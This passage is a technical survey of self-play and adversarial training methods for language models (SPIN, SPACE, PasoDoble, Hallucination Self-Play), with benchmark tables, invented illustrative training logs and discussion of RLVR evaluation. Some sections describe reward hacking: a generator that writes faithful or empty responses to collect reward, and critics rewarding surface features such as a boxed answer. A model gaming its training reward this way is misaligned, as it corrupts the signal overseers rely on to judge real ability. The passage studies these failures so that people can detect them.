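At first the two models are identical, so g is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If λ is 0.1 and the new model makes y 100 times more likely and y′ 100 times less likely, the loss falls to 0.34. This is the same loss as in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on ranked pairs of responses, except that the reference response is always treated as the preferred one, so nobody has to rank the pairs.

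The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter version of Mistral. The average covers six benchmarks, three of which appear separately:

| | Average | GSM8K (school mathematics) | TruthfulQA | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 |
| Iteration 0 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 |
| Iteration 1 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 |
| Iteration 2 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 |
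| Iteration 3 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 |
| Iteration 3, then DPO | 64.05 | 37.98 | 60.07 | 59.68 |

Another round of ordinary imitation on the same data lowered the average score to 57.23, so the comparison with the model's own responses helped. DPO alone, on 62,000 pairs ranked by GPT-4, reached 61.31.

SPIN's reference responses came from UltraChat, a set of conversations generated with OpenAI's models, though Chen and colleagues call them human data. SPIN was therefore learning to match another language model, which weakens the claim that it needed no stronger model to learn from.

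Learning should stop once the model matches its references. At that point y and y′ come from the same distribution, so they don't differ on average and the old model already minimizes the loss. Chen and colleagues accept that this limits how much the method can improve a model. The shrinking gains fit that explanation, but the experiment also cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two iterations and raised λ from 0.1 to 5 for the last one. These changes made the updates smaller, which would have reduced the gains anyway.

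The choice of λ matters a great deal in theory. Chen and colleagues derive that a full optimization gives

p_new ∝ p_old · (p_data/p_old)^(1/λ)

A full update with λ at 1 makes the model match the data exactly, but with λ at 0.1 the model overshoots. Suppose the references choose one of two answers 60 percent of the time and the model chooses it 50 percent of the time. At 0.1, one full update takes the model to 98 percent and the next takes it to almost zero. Each full update multiplies the error in log-odds by 1 − 1/λ, so repeated updates converge only if λ is greater than one half. The runs at 0.1 probably stayed stable because two passes through the data at a low learning rate complete only a small part of a full update.

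### SPACE: scoring each response separately

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, found SPIN unstable in their own runs. They blame its reliance on the gap between two responses. If the model's response is identical to the reference, the gap is zero for any set of new weights, so all weights are equally good. This explanation covers only an extreme case, since two long responses are almost never identical. When the responses differ but come from the same distribution, SPIN's loss still favours leaving the model unchanged.

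They also observed, more convincingly, that the probability of the reference responses fell during SPIN training, but that of the model's own responses fell further. The gap between the two widened, so the loss fell even though the model was moving away from its examples.

SPACE scores the two responses independently. If r(y) is log(p_new(y)/p_old(y)) and σ is the function that turns a score into a probability, its loss with equal numbers of real and generated responses is

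L = −log σ(r(y)) − log σ(−r(y′))

This is the original GAN discriminator's loss, with σ(r) in place of D. The following examples show the difference, with λ at 0.1 for SPIN:

| Change in log-probability of reference | Change for own response | SPIN loss | SPACE loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| +5 | −5 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| −10 | −20 | 0.31 | 10.00 |

SPIN doesn't distinguish between the last two rows, whereas SPACE heavily penalizes the last one. SPACE also has no λ, and fully optimizing its loss recovers the data distribution without overshooting.

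Wang and colleagues trained the Mistral-7B base model on 50,000 UltraChat examples with both methods. The average covers ten benchmarks:

| | SPIN, average | SPACE, average | SPIN, GSM8K | SPACE, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.42 | 48.42 | 37.68 | 37.68 |
| Iteration 0 | 48.51 | 50.18 | 38.29 | 41.32 |
| Iteration 1 | 47.82 | 51.48 | 32.85 | 45.41 |
| Iteration 2 | 49.33 | 51.83 | 40.26 | 45.55 |
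| Iteration 3 | 48.61 | 52.03 | 34.87 | 45.84 |
| Iteration 4 | 48.57 | 52.43 | 34.70 | 46.02 |

SPIN's swings of 5 to 7 points on GSM8K are too large to be sampling noise in the test, which has 1,319 problems and a standard error of about 1.3 points. But SPIN's scores rose steadily in its own paper, where training started from a fine-tuned model and took smaller steps towards the end. Some of the instability may come from the setup.

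Most of SPACE's gain came in the first two iterations. Generating three responses per reference instead of one raised the first iteration's average to 51.25, but by iteration 2 the averages were the same. Generating three took nearly three times as long, about 11 hours per iteration instead of 4 on eight H100 GPUs. A team with limited compute should start with one response per reference.

### Critics that learn from expert answers

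Papers now use "adversarial" for two kinds of language-model loop. In one, a critic learns to tell expert answers from the model's, as in a GAN. In the other, a proposer tries to write tasks that a solver fails.

The critic-based loops descend from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. GAIL trains a discriminator to distinguish an expert's behaviour from the policy's, and rewards the policy for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The expert's demonstrations serve as the reference, so the method needs no hand-written reward. SPIN has the same aim, but GAIL uses separate networks for the discriminator and the policy.

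*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) applies the idea to reasoning, using questions with expert answers and no program to mark the model's work. The critic is given an expert answer and a model answer to the same question and must identify the expert's. The policy is rewarded when the critic picks the model's answer instead. Comparing the two answers helps stabilize training because the critic doesn't have to maintain an absolute scale as the policy changes. The critic and policy train together by reinforcement learning. The method outperformed other verifier-free methods on Countdown puzzles, mathematics problems and poetry.

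Adversarial distillation replaces the expert with a stronger model, the teacher, whose responses the student model learns to imitate. A discriminator learns to tell the teacher's responses from the student's, and its score becomes the student's reward. This requires only the teacher's text, so it works even when the teacher's interface doesn't return token probabilities. The discriminator keeps training as the student changes, which makes it harder to exploit than a frozen judge.

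This kind of critic rewards resemblance to expert answers, and how well resemblance tracks correctness depends on what the critic can detect. If expert answers always end with a boxed result, the critic will probably learn to detect the box before it learns any mathematics. Once the model has copied the box, the critic has to rely on some other difference. Errors the critic can't detect never affect the reward, so a critic that can't check a proof can't train a model to write a valid one. Anyone using such a loop for reasoning should regularly test the model on a small reserved set of questions with known answers.

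### PasoDoble: a proposer against a solver

In PasoDoble (2025), Zhang, Huang and colleagues ask whether two language models can train against each other like the networks in a GAN. There are no real samples to match, however, so the GAN proof doesn't apply. The two models start from the same pretrained weights and go through an initial fine-tuning stage. Training then goes like this:

1. Draw a passage from a collection of mathematical pretraining text.
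2. Have the proposer write a question and its answer from the passage.
3. Let the solver attempt the question several times, with a reward for matching the proposer's answer.
4. Reward the proposer for valid questions that the solver often gets wrong and that differ from recent ones.
5. Keep only valid questions of suitable difficulty for training the solver.

The proposer's answer serves as the answer key, and no interpreter or document checks it. Suppose the right answer is 12 and the proposer writes 15. If one of the solver's 8 attempts gives 15 and the others give 12, the question looks hard and the proposer earns a high reward. With GRPO's normalization, the wrong attempt would get an advantage of +2.65 and each correct one −0.38. The filter can remove questions that the solver never "solves", but it would keep this one because one attempt matches the proposer's answer.

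An offline mode stabilizes training by updating only one model at a time. The proposer first trains for several steps against a frozen solver, and its valid questions are saved in a buffer. The proposer is then frozen while the solver trains on those questions.

Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 26.84 to 39.59 percent for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and from 35.27 to 51.23 percent for Qwen3-4B-Base. The base models' prompts included four worked examples and the trained models' prompts included none, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. The 1.7B solver started at 45 percent on MATH-500, passed the base model's score within 20 steps and peaked at 67 percent at step 360. The fast early gain may partly come from learning to present answers properly, but the solver kept improving for hundreds of steps, which suggests that it also learned something more from the questions.

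Zhang and colleagues describe the training as unsupervised. Nobody labels the questions, but the loop uses a curated collection of mathematical text and an initial fine-tuning stage, so calling it "zero" would be misleading.

### Hallucination Self-Play: a forger against a detector

*Hallucination Self-Play* trains a detector to check whether a response is faithful to a source document. A generator, built from the same base model, reads a question and a document and writes a response that the document doesn't support. Its reward is 1 − s, where s is the share of ten attempts in which the frozen detector catches the response, except that the reward is 0 if the detector misses it every time. The detector then trains on the frozen generator's responses and on faithful responses from the base model.

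The obvious way for the generator to cheat is to write a faithful response, which the detector will rarely flag as a hallucination. The generator then earns a high reward, and the detector trains on a false label. To prevent this, a response can earn reward only if it lacks the correct answer or names a person, place or other entity that appears in neither the question nor the document. The correct answers come from HotpotQA, a public question-answering dataset. The generator next learned to refuse or write empty remarks, so such responses now earn −1.

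The gates are only approximate. If the question is where a scientist was born and the response correctly states where she studied, the response lacks the answer but contains no falsehood. Unless the check for evasive responses catches it, the detector will learn to flag a true statement.

Without the gates, the generator's average reward reached 1.0, and none of ten hand-checked responses contained a hallucination. With the full method, nine of ten did. Ten responses are too few to measure either rate well, but the difference is too large to be chance. (Under the published formula, a reward from ten attempts can't exceed 0.9, so anyone reimplementing the method should check how the released code computes it.)

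The main results are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RAGTruth, a benchmark with human-marked hallucinations. F1 combines the share of hallucinated responses that the detector finds with the share of its warnings that are right:

| Detector | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| With reasoning, trained on its own filtered reasoning | 67.4 |
| The same, then RLVR on human labels | 70.1 |
| With reasoning, self-play round 1 | 72.9 |
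| With reasoning, self-play round 2 | 73.8 |
| With reasoning, self-play round 3 | 74.3 |
| Without reasoning, fine-tuned on human labels | 78.9 |
| The same, then one round of self-play | 80.5 |

The paper emphasizes that three rounds of self-play, without outside supervision, nearly matched the 74.5 that GPT-4o scored when it wrote out its reasoning. But human labels helped to select the reasoning for the detector's initial training, and HotpotQA supplied answers for the gates. A detector trained on human labels without writing out any reasoning scored 4.6 points higher than the self-play detector did after three rounds. Self-play then improved that detector too, so it seems more useful as a supplement to labelled data than as a replacement.

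Training the generator mattered most in the second round. On a separate collection of 11 detection tasks, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 82.5 after its initial fine-tuning:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator trained each round | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Fixed generator | 83.3 | 73.6 |

A fixed generator worked almost as well as a trained one for one round, but a second round with the same amount of reinforcement learning left the detector well below its starting point. A team that doesn't want to train a generator should therefore stop after one round, which gains 0.8 points compared with 1.9 for two rounds of the full method.

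## Watching a run and judging what it taught

A training reward can keep rising while the model gets worse, so every run needs at least one measurement that training doesn't optimize. The best is accuracy on an audited set of a few hundred tasks that never enter training and whose answers a person has confirmed. Other measurements mainly help explain why that accuracy has changed.

### What to check, and in what order

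The first three checks apply to any loop, the fourth and fifth to loops with a proposer, and the sixth to loops with an opponent.

1. Reward against audited accuracy. Compare the two at every checkpoint. If only the reward rises, read about 50 rewarded outputs from training. Wrong answers among them point to the verifier, while correct ones suggest that the model is memorizing its training tasks.
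2. Entropy and output length. Falling entropy is normal, but a sudden fall deserves attention. If length jumps in either direction, look for empty responses, padding and text that hits the token limit.
3. The share of tasks with a solve rate of 0 or 1. These teach a GRPO solver nothing. Log the two separately, because a pile-up at 0 suggests broken or overly hard tasks, while one at 1 suggests easy tasks or a solver that has lost its variety.
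4. The share of proposals admitted. *Absolute Zero* fills short batches with old tasks, so the solver's curves can look normal after the proposer has almost stopped producing valid ones.
5. The variety and form of proposed tasks. Count near-duplicates, track simple features such as length, and read 20 tasks at each checkpoint.
6. Strength against a freshly trained opponent. Freeze the policy and train a new adversary against it, as in the attacks on KataGo. This takes the most compute, so save it for checkpoints you might keep.

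The first check can reveal a problem even when the verifier is sound. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the MATH training set. After the fifth pass, its success rate on the training problems rose from 68.7 to 77.1 percent, but its validation accuracy stayed at about 72 percent. They interpret this as overfitting. Over the whole run, the share of problems the model solved in at least 7 of 8 rollouts grew from 16 to 64 percent.

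### An invented training log

Suppose a 4-billion-parameter model writes its own mathematics questions and attempts each one 8 times, with a reward for matching the majority answer. The gate rejects only malformed questions, and the audited set has 400 problems. All the figures in this log are invented:

| Step | Reward | Audited accuracy | Entropy | Tokens per response | Solve rate 0 or 1 | Proposals admitted | Near-duplicates |
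|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 41% | 0.60 | 620 | 22% | 64% | 6% |
| 50 | 0.60 | 47% | 0.48 | 680 | 25% | 66% | 7% |
| 100 | 0.66 | 51% | 0.40 | 710 | 29% | 63% | 9% |
| 150 | 0.73 | 52% | 0.31 | 700 | 37% | 61% | 14% |
| 200 | 0.81 | 48% | 0.19 | 640 | 55% | 60% | 27% |
| 250 | 0.90 | 39% | 0.08 | 510 | 78% | 62% | 45% |
| 300 | 0.96 | 28% | 0.03 | 390 | 91% | 59% | 61% |

The run should stop at step 200, and the weights from step 150 should be kept. The 4-point drop at step 200 amounts to 16 problems. If the model failed 38 problems it had previously solved and solved 22 it had previously failed, the standard error of the change is about √60, or 8 problems, so the drop alone could be due to chance. But the reward rose over the same 50 steps, and the share of tasks with no learning signal jumped from 37 to 55 percent. Stopping does little harm, because the run can resume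 if a larger test shows no decline.

The columns point to different causes:

- Reward and accuracy move in opposite directions, so the majority vote has become a poor guide to correctness.
- Entropy falls and more tasks have a solve rate of 0 or 1. In a voting loop that rate can't be 0, so the rollouts on these tasks all agree. Together with falling accuracy, this points to consensus collapse.
- Responses get shorter, which rules out padding. The model is probably skipping steps that it no longer needs for agreement.
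- The share of admitted proposals barely changes, so a flood of malformed questions isn't to blame.
- Near-duplicates become common, so the proposer is degenerating too. Most of the rise comes after entropy has already fallen by half, which suggests that the solver's collapse came first.

To confirm the diagnosis, someone should work out the answers to 50 tasks on which all rollouts agreed. Restarting from step 150 with the same settings would probably end the same way, so the next run needs some answers from outside the model. The final score should come from a different test set, because choosing the best checkpoint on the audited set slightly inflates that checkpoint's 52 percent score.

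Training logs can fail to show that a run is getting worse. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base for 15 rounds. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 43.0 percent in round 4 and ended at 28.9 percent. Entropy, reward variance and two measures of text variety fluctuated throughout and did not reflect the decline, so a team watching only those four measures could have trained for 11 rounds past the peak.

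### Pass@k

Accuracy on a single attempt captures only part of what training changes. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A benchmark's score is the average over its problems. Since p is unknown, evaluators usually sample n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones and compute

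1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 correct attempts out of 10, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 0.53. Putting p = 0.2 into the first formula would give 0.49, and this shortcut is too low on average.

A model can improve at k = 1 and get worse at k = 256. Suppose a benchmark has two problems. Training raises the success rate on the easy one from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers it on the hard one from 0.02 to 0.001:

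| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 45% |
| 8 | 57% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 53% |
| 256 | Over 99% | 61% |

The base model overtakes the trained one at k = 4. With many attempts, the base model almost always solves the easy problem too, so the two differ mainly on the hard problem, which the trained model is less likely to solve.

Which value of k matters most depends on how people will use the model. A chatbot gives one answer, so pass@1 matters most. A theorem prover can make hundreds of attempts and use Lean to check which proofs are valid, so a drop in pass@k at large k means it proves fewer theorems.

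### Whether RLVR adds new abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossover in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. They compared base models with RLVR-trained versions, mostly using Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was behind at small k but led by about 9 points at k = 128. They conclude that RLVR makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, but does not add new ones.

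Several other results support this. The base model solved nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that its trained version solved. It also assigned high probability to the trained model's responses, although that test used only two problems. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's didn't close the gap, so lost entropy explains only part of it. By contrast, a model that learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed well ahead of its base model as k grew.

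Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score when k is large, so Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution had valid reasoning, so guessing can't account for most of the result.

Yue and colleagues received a runner-up award for best paper at NeurIPS, but the dispute continued. ProRL claimed the opposite after long training runs, that enough training expands what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that both results can be right. It derives that the base model must overtake the trained one at large k if training lowers success on enough hard problems that the base model solves only rarely, and that there is no crossover without such losses.

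*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also traces the loss to problems that the base model rarely solves. At a success rate of 1 percent, all the rollouts in a group of 8 fail 92 percent of the time, so training seldom has a correct solution to reinforce. A group in which every rollout fails produces no GRPO update, so the loss in GRPO runs presumably comes from updates on other problems.

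Chen and colleagues argue that a drop in the total number of problems solved can hide new abilities. Some problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, while a larger number that it had solved were no longer solved. Chance alone can produce such changes. If a problem's true success rate is 1 in 256, an unchanged model given two tests of 256 attempts each has a 23 percent chance of failing the problem in the first test and solving it in the second.

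Their other experiment is stronger evidence. They updated the model only on problems where all 8 rollouts had failed, making the sampled wrong answers less likely, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. (Plain GRPO can't do this.) Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), the method they built on this finding, gives more weight to problems with fewer successes:

| | MATH-500, k = 1 | MATH-500, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 |
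|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5 | 96.2 | 7.4 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 77.5 | 93.0 | 10.8 | 46.7 |
| BBG | 75.6 | 96.6 | 9.9 | 63.3 |

The AIME gain at k = 256 is only three problems out of 30, so the MATH-500 comparison is more reliable. It shows that most of the single-attempt gain is possible without a loss at large k. Stopping earlier also limits that loss. Between passes 5 and 20 of ordinary RLVR, the average over two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3 to 37.7 percent at k = 1 but fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent at k = 256.

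The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that making existing steps more reliable lets a model solve longer problems that it couldn't solve before. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80 percent of the time. It then succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises the reliability of each step to 95 percent, it succeeds about once in 13. The base model could already do every step, but it would almost never have produced the full solution in 256 attempts.

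*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed the model's output distribution but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors, which supports the view that training sharpens existing abilities. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that reinforcement learning sharpens selection where the base model already succeeds and may unlock new behaviour near the limit of its ability. This conclusion fits the evidence best, so a result on easy benchmarks shouldn't settle whether training produces new behaviour on hard ones.

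### Gains from useless rewards

Before crediting a reward for an improvement, it helps to ask whether a useless reward would have done the same. Shao and colleagues (2025) raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score with random rewards. They also saw gains from wrong rewards and from rewards based only on format, according to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026). Gupta and Joshi report that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, a contest held after the model's release.

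Evidence suggests that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen MATH-500 during pretraining, a problem known as test contamination. It could complete far more of the MATH-500 problems from their opening text than Llama-3.1-8B, which completed only 3.8 percent. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* proposes that useless rewards push the model from reasoning towards retrieving stored answers.

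*Exploration vs Exploitation* instead explains the effect through clipping and entropy. It notes that its training problems don't appear in the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, but the model could still have memorized test answers.

Contamination isn't the whole explanation either. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the questions with random tokens, kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and assigned rewards by coin toss. In 500 steps, a checkpoint of OLMo-2 improved from 20.5 to as much as 68.5 percent on held-out problems, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The model had no question and no useful reward, so it presumably became more likely to use skills it already had, such as reasoning step by step and giving an answer in the expected format. Random rewards had barely helped Llama and OLMo-2 models in earlier work, so the choice of checkpoint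 and prompt must matter a lot.

A convincing experiment therefore needs several controls:

- Several model families. A result that holds only for Qwen may depend on its pretraining data.
- Fresh tests, with problems published after the base model's training data ends. One AIME contest has only 15 problems, so it takes several to detect a small gain.
- Equal compute. The baseline should get as many generated tokens as the new method, including those that the proposer and any judge use.
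- Random and format-only rewards. Training the same model on the same prompts with each of these shows how much of the gain depends on correct verdicts.
- Lenient scoring of the base model. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any box in the response, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark, so some of its apparent errors had been formatting problems.

### What Absolute Zero training changes

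Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, applied the pass@k test to the Absolute Zero Reasoner, using Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Self-play helped at small k, but the base models did better at large k on coding problems and AIME. The loss at large k wasn't statistically significant, and they take this as a sign that self-play preserves more of the base model's abilities than RLVR does. That conclusion is premature, because the test may have been too small for a real loss to reach significance.

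The proposer made the tasks harder as training went on. Chae and colleagues took 800 output-prediction questions from different stages of training and had the 7-billion-parameter models attempt each one 8 times. Questions from later stages had lower solve rates and led to longer responses, especially from the trained model.

Entropy still collapsed, so harder tasks alone weren't enough to keep the solver's output varied. Entropy fell more slowly in a 3-billion-parameter run with a frozen proposer, probably because the shared weights received updates from only one role. The proposer's entropy stayed above the solver's throughout.

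In another experiment, the proposer earned the highest reward for tasks with a 50 percent solve rate instead of for the hardest solvable tasks. Final validation accuracy fell by 2 percent, even though the change should have given the solver a stronger signal. The reason may be that Absolute Zero's update compares rewards across tasks of the same type, so an even split between successes and failures on one task matters less than it does under GRPO.

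Chae and colleagues prove that self-play can't reach a solution to which the base model assigns zero probability. But language models give almost any text some probability, so the practical question is how fast a rare solution can become common. Another bound limits how much its probability can grow in one update, but this growth can compound. At a factor of 1.2 per update, 100 updates could make a solution 80 million times more likely. The main obstacle is finding the solution at all. If its probability is one in 100 million, 100,000 rollouts would have about a 0.1 percent chance of producing it even once.

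### Self-play as a source of training data

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that proposer-solver loops are better understood as pipelines for synthetic data. They point out in their slides that these loops are not zero-sum games and have no Nash equilibrium to approach, so the loops resemble an automatic curriculum more than AlphaZero. On this view, a loop keeps improving only if its data contain more learnable information with each iteration.

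Learnable information is structure that a model of a given size and computing budget can pick up and reuse. Liu and colleagues measure it with epiplexity, which they estimate by training a model on the data. For each batch, they take the loss when the model first sees it and subtract the loss of the fully trained model. These invented figures show how the measure works:

| Data | Loss on four batches when new | Final model's loss on each | Learnable information |
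|---|---|---|---|
| One trivial task, repeated | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tasks with a shared pattern | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Random text | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 |

Both trivial tasks and noise score low, the first because there is little to learn and the second because nothing can be learned.

In Liu and colleagues' first experiment, stronger proposers wrote tasks with more learnable information, and program-writing tasks contained more of it than the other two Absolute Zero task types. As solvers got larger, they extracted more of this information at first and then less. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to memorization, but the larger models may already have known more of the material. In the second experiment, they ran self-play on the same kinds of tasks. Learnable information fluctuated widely between iterations, and the solver eventually got worse.

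This supports the diagnosis that self-play doesn't reliably produce more to learn, but not the stronger claim in the title. A loop should be able to improve with a constant supply of new information, just as a student can learn from a series of equally demanding lessons. Neither experiment tests the proposed remedies, which are to update the proposer and verifier as the solver improves, increase the model's capacity, and have the loop seek outside information. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that epiplexity is new and not widely validated. They also say it is no substitute for task accuracy, because some learnable structure is useless for the task.

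Wang and colleagues tested a related measure as a stopping signal. After each round, they fitted a language model of 160 million parameters to that round's questions and answers. They compared its average loss per token on the next round's text with its loss on the text it was fitted to. The gain is the difference between the two, so losses of 1.5 and 1.2 give a gain of 0.3. A gain near zero means the new round mostly repeats patterns from the old one.

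Across six self-training methods, the gain fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two consecutive rounds below that level raised the average final accuracy from 39.0 to 46.3 percent, within a point of the best checkpoint. Measuring the gain added about 2 percent to each round's compute and required no correct answers, so it suits loops where an audited set is hard to build.

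The signal gives less warning than Wang and colleagues suggest. They date the decline in their R-Zero run to round 9, six rounds after the gain reached zero, but accuracy had already dropped from 43.0 to 38.3 percent by round 8. The gain could also stay high if the proposer drifted into gibberish, because gibberish is hard to predict. Gibberish would have near-zero epiplexity, so the two measures could be useful together.

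Outside data helped once the loop had run out of new material. Wang and colleagues used their measure to decide when to stop training, then added outside problems similar to the ones the model got wrong. This raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average mathematics score from 53.6 to 55.7.
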